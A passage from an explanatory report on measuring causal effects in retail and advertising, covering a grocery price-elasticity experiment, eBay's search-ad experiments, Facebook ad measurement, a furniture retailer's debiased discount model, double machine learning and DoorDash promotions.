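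The other corrections used an instrumental variable, something that changes the price but has no other connection to sales. A store might raise a $3.00 box of Cheerios to $3.10 because it paid more for the box, or because it expected strong demand. Sales after the rise show how shoppers respond to the price only in the first case, because in the second they also reflect the demand. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (Fosgerau and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in stores' costs in this way to estimate demand for breakfast cereals.

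The method follows from the equation behind the omitted-variable formula, Y = a + bX + cU + noise. Here X is the log of the price, Y is the log of the quantity sold, and U is the hidden confounder. Let Z be the instrument. The instrumental-variable estimate is the covariance of Z with sales divided by the covariance of Z with the price. Substituting the equation for Y gives

Cov(Z,Y)/Cov(Z,X) = b + c Cov(Z,U)/Cov(Z,X).

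If Z is unrelated to the confounder, Cov(Z,U) is zero and the estimate equals the true effect b. The instrument must also change the price substantially. If Cov(Z,X) is close to zero, even a slight relation between Z and U produces a large bias, and random error increases too.

An analyst can check in the data whether an instrument moves the price, but has to argue from knowledge of the business that it is unrelated to hidden causes of sales. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025), for example, argues for using wholesale costs because they depend on contracts with manufacturers and change less often than shop prices. For their experimental estimates, Bray and colleagues used the random multipliers from the grocery experiment as the instrument. These multipliers need no such argument, because the software set them without regard to demand.

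For the ordinary prices, they tried several instruments that other researchers have used:

- **Chain prices.** The instrument was the most common price of the same product at the chain's stores more than 20 miles away. The idea is that distant stores do not share local changes in demand. It predicted prices well, explaining 82% of their variation for the typical product, but hardly reduced the gap. A likely reason is that the chain set most prices for all its stores at once, so a discount timed for a holiday would appear in the distant stores too.
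- **Lagged prices.** Last week's price cannot respond to a surge in demand that begins this week. This did not help much either. If a season or an advertising campaign lasts several weeks, last week's price is confounded with it as well.
- **Wholesale prices.** Bray and colleagues could relate regular prices to wholesale prices for only 71 of the 409 products, and wholesale prices explained more than 30% of the variation in the expected direction for only 35. A national index of producer prices did worse, with 11 products.

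Bray and colleagues count wholesale prices among the corrections that failed. Chain prices had produced clear estimates that disagreed with the experiment, whereas wholesale prices mostly moved too little to produce useful estimates, partly because the records from before 2020 covered only six months. A chain with years of cost data might get better estimates.

Economic theory can also lead analysts to reject a good instrument. In the textbook model, a shop that sells one product should never set a price where the elasticity is between −1 and 0, because raising the price would increase revenue and leave the shop with less to buy and sell. An analyst who expects an elasticity below −1 would probably trust the chain-price estimate and suspect a mistake in any method that gave −0.34. Several researchers told Bray and colleagues that they had discarded such results because results like these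 would be hard to publish.

### The profit margins that the estimate implies

The main objection to the experimental estimate rests on the same theory. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the February 2026 revision. In The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, the reviewer Lars Roemheld considers what would happen if the chain raised its prices by 20%. With an elasticity of −0.34, it would sell about 7% less but take in about 12% more revenue. Roemheld estimates that a grocer like Kroger would increase its net profit margin from 2–3% to as much as 13–15%. Since grocers do not earn such margins, he suspects that the experiment underestimated how strongly shoppers respond to prices. He put the probability that the paper's main claim is true at about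 10%, with a range from 0 to 30%.

However, the ordinary estimate doesn't fit grocers' actual margins either. In the textbook model, a shop maximises profit when its gross margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −1.97 would call for a gross margin of 51%, about twice the 20–25% that Roemheld gives for Kroger. A margin of 20–25% would correspond to an elasticity between −4 and −5. Margins alone therefore give little reason to prefer the ordinary estimate.

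Both calculations leave out what a price rise does to the rest of the business. A shopper who comes in for cheap pasta may also buy sauce and cheese, and one who finds the pasta too expensive may switch to a competitor for good. Bray and colleagues suggest these as reasons a chain might keep prices low even when demand for each product responds little to price. Rady School of Management's *New research debunks fears of supermarket surge pricing with electronic shelf labels* (2025) reports the same argument from another study, in which Sanders took part: raising the price of even one item can send shoppers elsewhere.

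The experiment could not measure this risk well, because it raised some prices and lowered others. Roemheld notes that the total price of a typical basket may hardly have changed, which could have muted shoppers' response. Bray and colleagues had found similar elasticities after adjusting for the prices of other products in the category, but that does not show how shoppers would react if prices rose across the store. The estimate of −0.34 therefore applies to changes in individual prices, and cannot support Roemheld's calculation for a general rise of 20% or justify a chain in trying one.

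### Promotions, price levels and errors in the data

Another objection is that the experiment changed the kind of price change shoppers saw. Before the experiment, 93% of price changes came from temporary reductions, many of which the chain advertised. During the experiment, only 36% did. Shoppers may have overlooked random changes that came without a sign or a leaflet. If so, both estimates could be right, with −1.97 describing the response to an advertised offer and −0.34 the response to an unadvertised price change.

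Iyer's simulations suggest that this difference could matter more than the timing of promotions. In the simulated stores, the true elasticity was −2.5 for temporary cuts and −0.5 for changes in the regular price. A neural network trained on the stores' records overstated the response to a regular price change by a factor of 4.7 to 6.5, because it applied roughly the response it had learned from temporary cuts. At the grocery chain, the ordinary estimate was about 5.8 times the experimental one. When the simulated merchants promoted in weeks of high demand, the network overstated the effect of their plans by only 33 to 40%.

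But promotions cannot explain the whole gap at the grocery chain. When Bray and colleagues used only regular prices, the ordinary estimates still differed from the experimental ones by 0.85. They also found low elasticities when the random price changes were larger than the chain's usual changes, though shoppers should have been more likely to notice the larger ones.

The second reviewer, who is anonymous, questioned the equation, which assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price. The experiment moved prices to levels that the chain had rarely used, so if shoppers are more sensitive at some prices than at others, the two estimates could differ without any confounding. The reviewer suggested fitting a more flexible model but doubted that this would explain so large a gap.

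A simple calculation supports that doubt. If demand is a straight line with an elasticity of −0.34 at the usual price, the elasticity is about −0.25 at a price 20% lower and −0.44 at one 20% higher. Elasticity would have to vary with price far more than this to explain the gap. Bray and colleagues also estimated separate elasticities for random prices above and below the usual level, and both were close to the main result.

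Roemheld was also concerned that store staff might not have posted the assigned prices, and that products might have sold out after price cuts, which would hide some of the extra demand. The authors replied that stores used the assigned prices more than 95% of the time and that the prices customers actually paid gave similar results, according to The Unjournal's *Can a food-demand elasticity carry the weight we put on it?*, an AI-drafted summary that is still under review. They also added checks for stockouts and for whether shoppers noticed the changes. The gap remained when they compared stores with similar starting prices and similar-sized price changes.

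The revised paper, *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, has a softer title than the original, which said "cannot reproduce". Its abstract keeps the main figures of −0.34 and −1.97.

### What the chain could use its records for

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. At this chain, estimates from ordinary records greatly overstated how much shoppers responded to random changes in the prices of individual products, and the usual corrections did not fix the error. The cause is less certain. Promotions account for more than half of the overestimate, and hidden confounders such as shelf position could explain the rest, but nobody has measured them.

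A model that records only the price gives the same sales forecast for a price cut whether or not the chain also advertises the product and gives it a better shelf position. If the chain plans another advertised promotion of the usual kind, the forecast may still be good, because the advertising and shelf position will come with the discount. But if it wants to lower a regular price without them, the forecast could be several times too high.

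Isolating the effect of price requires varying prices deliberately, though not necessarily in as many as 82 stores. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, estimates from Dominick's soft-drink sales that about five independently randomised units, such as regions, would give as precise an estimate as about 700 units with ordinary price histories. Across nine other product categories, the median ratio was 40 to one. These figures compare only precision, and the ordinary histories would still be confounded.

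## eBay's search advertising

The likely confounders at the grocery chain were the retailer's own actions, such as moving a discounted product to a better shelf, but in search advertising the confounder is customers' intent to buy. A company usually pays a search engine each time someone clicks its advertisement, so it spends more when more people are looking for what it sells. Many of those people already meant to buy from it. Their intent raises both clicks and sales, and the company's records contain no measure of it.

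In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) measured the resulting error with experiments at eBay, where they worked. eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords, the search terms that trigger an advertisement, and its software updated the bids daily. Google advised advertisers to judge such spending by subtracting the cost of the advertisements from the revenue from sales made through them, then dividing by the cost. This formula counts every sale that follows a click as caused by the advertisement.

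### Searches for eBay by name

The first experiments concerned brand keywords, which contain the company's name, as in "ebay shoes". Someone who types this probably wants to reach eBay, and the results page usually has a paid eBay advertisement at the top and a free link to the site just below it.

In March 2012, eBay stopped its brand advertisements on Yahoo! and on Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6% compared with the weeks before, but most of that drop was seasonal. Using the traffic from Google and Yahoo! as a comparison, Blake and colleagues estimated that stopping the advertisements reduced clicks by only 0.5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the advertisement clicked the free link instead.

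When eBay repeated the test on Google in July, traffic fell by 3%, but this time there was no comparison group to remove the seasonal change. In January 2013, eBay switched off brand advertisements in a random half of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales. With so few regions, that test could have missed an effect of 1% or 2%.

### The regional experiment

Other keywords, such as "used gibson les paul", give advertising a better chance to work, because the person searching may not know that eBay sells the product. eBay tested these keywords with a Google feature that lets advertisers set different bids in different regions. Blake and colleagues drew 133 of the 210 media-market regions in the United States at random and divided them into groups of 68 and 65 with similar sales histories. A coin flip selected the group of 68 to go without the advertisements for 60 days,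 while the other 142 regions kept them.

In the 68 regions, purchases made within 24 hours of a click on a Google advertisement fell by more than 72%, but total sales hardly changed. The usual method counts those purchases as sales produced by advertising, and by that count eBay had lost most of them. Blake and colleagues estimated that the advertisements raised total sales by 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%.

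They then compared this result with a conventional analysis of data from the months before the experiment. A regression of sales on advertising spending, both in logarithms, implied that a 10% increase in spending raised revenue by about 9%. Adjusting for region and date lowered the estimate to 1.3%. This adjustment accounts for permanent differences between regions and for nationwide events such as holidays, but not for days when more people than usual in one region want to buy something.

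The return on spending follows from the effect on sales. If advertising raises revenue by a fraction β, then revenue R would have been R/(1 + β) without it, so advertising accounts for Rβ/(1 + β). For spending S, the return is

return = (β/(1 + β)) × R/S − 1.

Blake and colleagues used public figures because eBay's own were confidential. The public figures were $2,881 million in yearly U.S. revenue and $51 million in spending on search advertising. With β = 0.0066, the $51 million of advertising brought in about $19 million in revenue.

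| | Return on spending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on spending alone | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| Regression adjusted for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

The interval in the top row is very narrow, and the true value is far outside it. A return of 4,173% would mean that search advertising produced about three-quarters of eBay's American revenue. The adjusted figure implies a share of about 31%, which is easier to believe, so that figure might have done more harm.

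The experiment only narrowly rules out a profit. To pay for themselves, the advertisements had to raise sales by about 1.8%, just above the estimate's upper limit of 1.7%. The spending figure is also rough, because it is one month's reported spending times twelve. However, a separate regression in dollars, which did not need the public figures, estimated that each dollar of advertising brought in 20 cents, with an upper limit of about 51 cents.

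Errors in locating shoppers may have hidden part of the effect. eBay assigned purchases to regions by shipping address, and Google sometimes misjudged where a person was, which is why purchases after a click did not fall to zero in the 68 regions. If these errors diluted the effect by 28%, each dollar spent on ads brought in about 28 cents, and at most about 71 cents, so the ads still lost money.

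### New, infrequent and frequent buyers

The effect of the advertisements varied widely between customers. Blake and colleagues grouped shoppers by how many purchases they had made on eBay in the previous year. The advertisements significantly increased the number of new users and also increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice. The effect was close to zero among people who bought more than about three times a year and among those who had bought within the past two months, but large among those who had not bought for over a year.

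Blake and colleagues conclude that search advertising works by informing people. An occasional visitor may learn from an ad that eBay sells guitars, but a regular customer already knows this and will reach the site through a free link or by typing its address.

eBay also pays when frequent buyers click on its advertisements. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases through paid search. Suppose that 80 cents of every advertising dollar went to clicks by frequent buyers and had no effect, while the other 20 cents went to clicks by new and infrequent buyers and brought in 37 cents. The return on the second group would be 85%, but the average return would be −63%. A company that looked only at the average would stop all of this advertising, including the part that worked. If it relied on the regression instead, it would keep paying for clicks by both groups.

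Counting extra clicks would not have revealed the problem. When eBay switched off its non-brand advertisements, about 58% of the lost paid clicks were not replaced by other clicks to its site. A study by Google researchers had put the figure for advertisers in general at 89%. But shoppers often move between Google and eBay several times before they buy one item, so they can still make the purchase without one of those clicks.

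### The value of a new customer

Many people in the advertising business rejected the result. Search Engine Land's *eBay’s “Paid Search Is Ineffective” Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again* quotes Matt Ackley, who oversaw a pause in eBay's Google advertising in 2007. Ackley argued that paid search is good at attracting new customers, and that a company should credit it with part of what those customers spend in later years. He added that a company as large as eBay has fewer Americans left to recruit, so more of its advertising reaches existing customers.

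The experiment supports Ackley's point about new customers but did not last long enough to measure their value. At a return of −63%, each dollar of advertising brings in 37 cents immediately, so later purchases would have to bring in another 63 cents, 1.7 times the initial amount, to break even. That is possible if the new customers stay for several years. Blake and colleagues think the long-term benefit is small, because most of the money is spent on people who keep coming to the site without advertisements. This is a good reason to stop paying for frequent buyers' clicks, but it does not show what a new customer is worth. Google has since let advertisers bid differently for people who have visited their site before, so they can spend less on frequent buyers and still advertise to new customers.

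Search Engine Land also objected that eBay advertised badly. In 2012 its advertisements appeared on searches for "pink roses in a vase" and "winning lotto numbers". A company that chose its keywords more carefully might earn a better return than −63%. Still, the conventional regression was wrong about the return on eBay's advertisements, and better keywords would not remove the confounding.

### How other firms responded to the news

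The eBay paper came out in March 2013, and the *Harvard Business Review*, the BBC and *The Economist* all covered it. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, examined whether other firms then changed their brand advertising. They followed 1,148 firms on Bing from October 2011 to May 2015.

Not every firm had reason to copy eBay, which had not faced a rival bidding on its name. When a firm with such a rival withdraws its own advertisement, the rival's advertisement moves to the top of the page and takes about 18 percentage points of the clicks on average. Rao and Simonov therefore compared 395 firms that seldom faced such a rival with 145 that nearly always did.

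Brand advertising had been spreading in both groups. After the news, its average frequency was 9.3 percentage points higher than before among firms with rivals, but only 2.5 points higher among firms without them. The difference of 6.8 points is about 11% of the usual level among firms without rivals. Almost all of the difference came from firms that did not advertise on their names at all, so Rao and Simonov conclude that about 11% of the firms in eBay's position gave up the practice. Most firms in that group carried on as before, and brand advertising among them did not fall, so the 11% figure depends on the comparison with firms that had rivals.

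Firms that doubted whether eBay's result applied to them could have run the same test by pausing their advertisements for a few weeks. To look for signs of such tests, Rao and Simonov measured how often the share of searches showing a firm's advertisement changed by at least 50 percentage points from one week to the next. About 2% of firms made a change this large in any given week, and the rate did not rise after the news.

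Many firms already had useful evidence in their records. Of the 395 without rivals, 72% had suddenly changed their brand advertising at least once during the period, either as a test or because a budget ran out. Rao and Simonov compared the weeks on either side of these changes and estimated that brand advertising raised the chance of a click through to the firm's site by 2.9 percentage points. Randomised trials on Bing gave 1.4 to 2 points, so the estimate was somewhat too high, but it was much closer than the 40 points a naive measure would give. Firms whose records showed almost no effect were still as likely to be advertising at the end of the period as firms whose records showed a large one.

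Rao and Simonov suggest that the people who buy the advertisements have little reason to check whether they work. A marketing manager who proves that past spending was wasted may lose part of the budget. Brand advertisements also make the manager's other advertising look cheaper by lowering the average cost per click. In an example with realistic figures, a click costs 6 cents on the firm's own name and 80 cents on other keywords. If a fifth of the searches are for the name, the average falls from 80 cents to 32. Alternatively, the managers may never have read about eBay, and the bidding data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

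### Facebook campaigns with and without experiments

eBay is one company with an unusually well-known name. A much larger comparison comes from Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, who studied 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each one, Facebook withheld the advertisement from a random control group. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers set the control group aside and compared people who had seen the advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but had not.

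These two groups differ because Facebook decides who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond. The researchers adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features of the users and campaigns, using either double machine learning or matching, which compares people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the advertisement raised an outcome among people who saw it.

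| | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical Facebook campaign worked, but even the better method estimated the median effect on purchases at nearly five times the experimental value. Both methods were usually more accurate than an unadjusted comparison. They were less accurate for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser and were probably more likely to buy anyway.

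Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds a new auction for each advertising space, using predictions that it updates constantly, and it does not keep everything that went into each auction. It therefore creates a confounder that its own analysts cannot fully reconstruct afterwards. Advertisers, who have far less data, would presumably do no better. An earlier comparison of 15 American campaigns had similar results. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) reports that in half of them, every non-experimental method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three.

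### Predicting effects from past experiments

Few advertisers want to run an experiment for every campaign. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer propose using past experiments to estimate the effects of campaigns that were run without one. Their model treats each past experiment as one training example and learns to predict its result from facts about the campaign, such as its budget, audience and last-click count, which is the number of purchases or other responses credited to a click in the previous seven days.

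Intent to buy confounds the last-click count, but the model uses the experiments to estimate how far the count tends to be wrong, rather than treating the count as the effect. For example, last-click counts averaged twice the true effect in travel and 1.2 times the true effect in e-commerce. A simple correction would halve the count for a new travel campaign, and the full model makes finer adjustments of the same sort.

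The model was trained on 2,226 experimental results from Meta, Facebook's parent company. It explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar among campaigns not used in training, compared with 19% for raw last-click counts. Some of the model's inputs came from the same users as the results it predicted, which could make it look more accurate than it is, but the distortion is probably small because the median experiment had 7.4 million users. The model is a smaller improvement for advertisers who judge a campaign by whether its effect passes a set threshold. Its verdict differed from the experiment's in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last-click counts.

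The model needs many experiments, and they have to resemble the campaigns it is used on. With only 50 training results, it explained 37% of the variation. It explained 72% for advertisers absent from the training data. A model trained on campaigns from 2019 explained 60% of the variation in 2020, compared with 81% for one trained on the same number of results from 2020. Retraining helps in this case because the new data include new experiments. Adding more campaigns without experiments would not provide any results for correcting the model's predictions.

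Amazon's advertising business, where Gordon and Zettelmeyer now also hold appointments, already uses a version of the method. But the results from Meta may not carry over to search engines. People on Facebook are mostly browsing, so a click followed by a purchase is fairly good evidence that the ad had some effect. On a search engine, a click often comes from someone who was already looking for the product, and Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that last-click counts would predict effects as well there.

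## A furniture retailer's discount model and its statistical corrections

Meta could use thousands of past experiments to correct its click counts, but a retailer without experiments has to correct for confounding using its ordinary records. Beyond Inc, an online furniture retailer in Utah, built one such correction into the software that sets its discounts. *A Debiased Machine Learning Framework for Optimizing Price Promotion within E-commerce* (Zhang, Nurbavliyev and colleagues, KDD's *3rd Workshop on Causal Inference and Machine Learning in Practice*, 2025) describes the system.

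A model first predicts how many units of each product will sell per day at discounts of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%. An optimiser then picks one of the six discounts for each product. It maximises total revenue, counted at prices before the discount, while keeping the total cost of discounts within a budget:

maximise the sum of price × predicted sales, with the sum of price × predicted sales × discount below the budget.

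Suppose the model predicts that a $100 lamp will sell 10 units at full price and 12 at a 10% discount. The discount would add $200 of revenue and use $120 of the budget. The optimiser compares such offers across millions of products and gives the deepest discounts to the products whose sales seem to respond most. It therefore needs an estimate of how sales of the same product would change with the discount.

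### Why a 5% discount looked best

The company's records covered more than half a million products over two months. The table shows average daily sales per product at each discount, followed by the predictions of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and of a neural network. "Corrected" marks the versions trained with Beyond's correction.

| Discount | Actual average | LightGBM | LightGBM, corrected | Network | Network, corrected |
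|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.084 | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.099 |
| 5% | 0.543 | 0.372 | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| 10% | 0.418 | 0.299 | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 15% | 0.448 | 0.313 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.330 |
| 20% | 0.308 | 0.202 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.393 |
| 25% | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.346 | 0.294 | 0.451 |

Products at a 5% discount sold far more than products at 25%, and the uncorrected LightGBM model attributed much of that difference to the discount. It predicted that the average product would sell less at 25% off than at full price. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that popular products tended to get the 5% discount.

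In a constructed example, a popular lamp sells 20 units a week at full price and a slow-selling wardrobe sells 4. Each percentage point of discount adds 0.2 units a week to sales of either product. Staff sell the lamp at full price in half the weeks and at 10% off in the other half. They discount the wardrobe by 15% in half the weeks and by 25% in the other half.

| | Discount | Weekly sales |
|---|---|---|
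| Lamp | 0% | 20 |
| Lamp | 10% | 22 |
| Wardrobe | 15% | 7 |
| Wardrobe | 25% | 9 |

A straight line through all four rows slopes downwards, at −0.54 units per point of discount. Popularity is the confounder.

### Subtracting each product's average

The correction compares each product only with itself, by subtracting the product's average discount and average sales from each of its rows. The lamp averages a 5% discount and 21 units sold, so its two rows become −5 points with −1 unit, and +5 points with +1 unit. The wardrobe averages 20% and 8 units, and its rows become the same pairs. A line through these differences has a slope of 0.2 units per point, which is the true effect.

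The reason is visible in the equation for product i in week t:

sales = aᵢ + b × discount + noise,

where aᵢ is the product's usual popularity. The average over all weeks also contains aᵢ, so subtracting the average removes it, whatever its size. The analyst does not need to know why a product is popular. Economists call this method fixed effects and normally use it with linear regression. Zhang and colleagues trained LightGBM and the neural network on the differences instead, so that the response to a discount could vary between products. The models also received the other inputs, such as price, category and week of the year, both as they stood and as differences from the product's average.

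All the corrected models predict that sales rise with each increase in the discount, consistent with economic theory. Zhang and colleagues use this to test whether a model has captured the causal effect. The test is weak, because the uncorrected network failed it only between 20% and 25%, and the promotion model in the basket-size example would pass it with an effect six times too large.

The corrected models' predictions also differ, although both models pass the test. LightGBM predicts that a 25% discount raises sales by about half, from 0.224 to 0.346, while the network predicts that it more than quadruples them. Suppose a product costs the retailer 60% of its full price, so that a 25% discount cuts the margin on each unit from 40% of that price to 15%. The discount would then reduce daily profit by 42% according to LightGBM's figures, but increase it by 71% according to the network's.

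Beyond chose LightGBM, which explained 70% of the variation in sales in the test data, while the network explained 69%. The correction had raised LightGBM's figure from 62%. But the two models' estimates of the effect differ by a factor of three, and a one-point advantage in forecasting is little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

In a linear regression with the same correction, the first 5 points of discount add 0.206 units a day, more than the next 20 points combined (0.176). Shoppers may respond to any discount, whatever its size. But products in a campaign may also get a better place on the website, or campaigns may have run in busier weeks. In either case, the model would credit the discount with sales that something else produced.

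### The two-week test

Beyond then ran a two-week experiment on about 3 million products, divided at random into two groups. The new system set discounts for one group and the old system for the other. Revenue was 3% higher and profit 2% higher in the group with the new system, and both differences were statistically significant. The company adopted the new system.

This is much better evidence than the shape of a curve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. The old system used a different tree-based model, XGBoost, without the correction, so part of the gain may come from the change of model or from more accurate forecasts.

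Randomising by product can also exaggerate the gain. A shopper who buys a sofa from one group usually does not buy a similar sofa from the other. If the new system raised sales in its own group by 1.5% and all of the extra sales came from the old system's group, the test would show a difference of about 3% even though the company's total revenue had not changed. The optimiser also leaves out this substitution, because it treats each product's sales as unaffected by discounts on other products. Randomising whole categories or regions would have reduced the problem.

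Both groups had the same discount budget, so the experiment tested how well each system divided the money between products, not whether the budget was worth spending. If a model overestimated the effect of discounts by the same factor for every product, the optimiser would still divide a fixed budget in roughly the same way. The error would cause harm only when managers used the estimates to set the budget's size.

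### Hidden factors that change over time

Subtracting averages removes only what stays constant. If a hidden factor U changes from week to week, with effect c on sales, the equation for the differences is

sales − average sales = b × (discount − average discount) + c × (U − average U) + noise.

Subtracting the averages removes the product's popularity but not U. In the basket-size example, households switched to larger trips as the retailer doubled its discount. The average discount over the two periods is 7.5 points and the average basket is $44.50, so the differences from the averages are −2.5 points and −$3.50 in the first period, and +2.5 points and +$3.50 in the second. Their ratio is $1.40 per point, the same as before the subtraction, but the true effect is $0.20.

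Unsold stock can cause the same problem at a furniture retailer. Suppose the wardrobe goes out of fashion and would sell 3 fewer units a week at any discount. Unsold wardrobes pile up, so staff raise the discount from 15% to 25%. Sales fall from 7 to 6, and a deeper discount appears to reduce sales even when the analyst compares the wardrobe only with itself. That comparison removes fixed differences between fast-selling and slow-selling products, but it doesn't remove the change in demand that led staff to raise the discount.

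Beyond's model has some protection because its inputs include the week of the year. In two months of data each week occurs once, so the model can use the week to account for a rise in demand that all products share, as long as discounts differ between products within that week. In the basket-size example, the records contain only one average discount per week, so a separate adjustment for every week would leave no variation in the discount to learn from. Week numbers also wouldn't help much in data from several years, because week 20 has the same number before and after the change in habits.

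Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, state the condition that comparisons within a store or product must meet. Prices may depend in any way on the usual strength of demand for that store or product, but at least two of them must be unrelated to temporary changes in demand, as when a retailer fixes its prices for the season in advance. The paper is mainly about what to do when each store has tried only two or three prices, which makes an estimate from that store's data alone very noisy. Pooling data across stores reduces the noise but brings back the confounding from differences between stores, and in one of the paper's examples it reverses the sign of the estimated price effect.

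Gupta and Kamble's solution is to train one model across all stores. The model is given every price a store has charged, since those prices are a clue to how strong demand is there, but the sales at two of the prices are withheld. It is trained to predict the sales at one of the two, picked at random, without being given which one. It cannot do this well by learning the sales at a single price, so it has to learn how that store's sales change with price. In simulations with strong confounding, this method recovered the true price effects better than ordinary pooling. On real retail data, they could check only that it predicted the withheld sales better, which does not directly test the price effect.

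Beyond's system retrains continuously on data that now come from its own discounts. As in the basket-size example, retraining helps only if some of the changes in discount are unrelated to demand. If a product's discount stays the same from one campaign to the next, the difference is zero and the new records add nothing to the estimate.

### Double machine learning

Fixed effects need no record of the confounder, provided it doesn't change. Double machine learning handles confounders that do change, but it needs a record of them. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) set out the method, which takes three steps:

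1. Train a model to predict the action from the recorded confounders, and subtract the prediction from the action that actually occurred.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Fit a line to the two remainders. Its slope is the estimated effect.

In the example of the useless coupon from the start of the report, suppose the shop records which customers are frequent shoppers. The first model predicts a 0.8 chance of a coupon for them and 0.2 for the others. A frequent shopper with a coupon therefore has a remainder of 0.2, and one without has a remainder of −0.8. The second model predicts spending exactly, at $60 for frequent shoppers and $30 for the others, so every spending remainder is zero. The slope is then also zero, which is correct because the coupon has no effect on spending.

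If the shop has no record of how often people visit, its best predictions for every customer are a 0.5 chance of a coupon and $45 of spending. Coupon holders then have a coupon remainder of 0.5 and an average spending remainder of $9, while the others have −0.5 and −$9. The slope is $18, the same false effect that a plain comparison gives. The hidden confounder, visit frequency, still affects both remainders, and a better learning algorithm or a larger data set can't remove its influence.

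The method's main advantage is that it tolerates imperfect predictions. An error in only one of the models does little harm, because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors and on the square of the first model's error. If both errors are about 0.1, in units where the remainders have a typical size of 1, the bias is about 0.01. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that analysts can therefore use flexible algorithms whose errors shrink slowly as data accumulate. The errors must usually shrink faster than 1/n^¼, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records that is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, is about the size of the random error in an ordinary average.

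Flexible models can also memorise their training data, which would make the remainders too small. The standard remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the records into several parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others. *ddml* (2023), a paper on software for the method, explains that this keeps the prediction errors independent of the noise in the final regression.

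The reliability of the result depends mostly on how the firm chose its actions. *Estimating Marketing Component Effects* applies the method to 34 promotional emails that an online clothing retailer sent to more than 1.3 million customers in spring 2015. The retailer selected recipients by how recently, how often and how much they had bought, and the researchers had the same records, so a serious hidden confounder is unlikely. For one pair of emails, adjusting for this targeting reversed the conclusion about which worked better.

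The method greatly overstated the effects of Facebook's advertising. Gordon and colleagues point out that to do better, the platform would need to keep enough data from each auction to reconstruct the chance that an advertisement entered it, won it and then appeared on the screen. Because there are billions of auctions a day, they doubt any company would find this worth the cost.

### An estimate with the expected sign

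The Lowe's study, published in December 2025, also used double machine learning. When Gupta and Surendran adjusted for out-of-stock items and underperforming products as well as customers' negative perceptions, the estimated effect of slow-selling products on sales turned negative, which they call the correct sign.

The new sign is more believable, but it's weak evidence that the adjustment worked. An analyst who keeps adding controls (recorded variables to adjust for) until the result matches expectations will report the expected result whether or not it is true. Three possible controls can be combined in eight ways, including using none. If each combination had an independent 50% chance of giving a negative slope, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time. In practice the eight estimates would be similar, so the chance would be lower. Gupta and Surendran report only two combinations,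 and they had a separate reason to add the new controls, since an analysis of the data suggested that the controls overlapped with seller responsiveness.

The choice of controls has other problems. A seller who responds slowly may also restock slowly. Empty shelves would then be one of the ways that slow responses reduce sales, and adjusting for empty shelves would remove part of the effect. If Lowe's defines underperforming products by their sales, adjusting for underperformance is close to adjusting for the outcome.

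Gupta and Surendran had also reduced their data from 64 columns to 7 by repeatedly deleting any feature whose correlation with another was above 0.3. This makes a forecasting model easier to interpret, but it is risky for a causal estimate. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out a confounder causes the most bias when the confounder is strongly related to the action, and this rule would delete such a confounder if it kept the action.

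A surprising sign is still a good reason to look for a missing confounder, but it is a mistake to stop looking once the sign matches expectations. It is safer to choose the controls before seeing any estimates, based on how the business makes its decisions, and to report the result whatever its sign.

### DoorDash's personal offers

The delivery company DoorDash uses double machine learning to decide which customers get a promotion and how large it is. *Causal Machine Learning for Promotions* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two applications, which differ in how much their training data relied on random assignment.

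One application concerns offers that encourage restaurant customers to try grocery and other deliveries. DoorDash had normally sent these offers to all eligible customers except a small, randomly chosen group, so comparing people with and without an offer within a campaign is a real experiment. Double machine learning therefore has little confounding to remove, and mainly helps to estimate how the effect varies between customers.

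Some comparisons in these data are not randomized. Customer segments received different offers, so a comparison of a dollar discount with free delivery could mistake differences between the customers for effects of the offers. Customers could also enter the same campaign again after about 28 days, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Xu and colleagues added each customer's earlier exposures as inputs. They also trained separate models for groups such as new customers, because mixing the groups had made the predictions worse.

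The researchers compared how well different methods ranked customers by the effect of an offer. On new data, double machine learning scored 8.03% on a measure where random targeting scores zero. A simpler method, which trains one model and compares its predictions with and without the offer, scored 31.81% on its training data but only 0.49% on new data.

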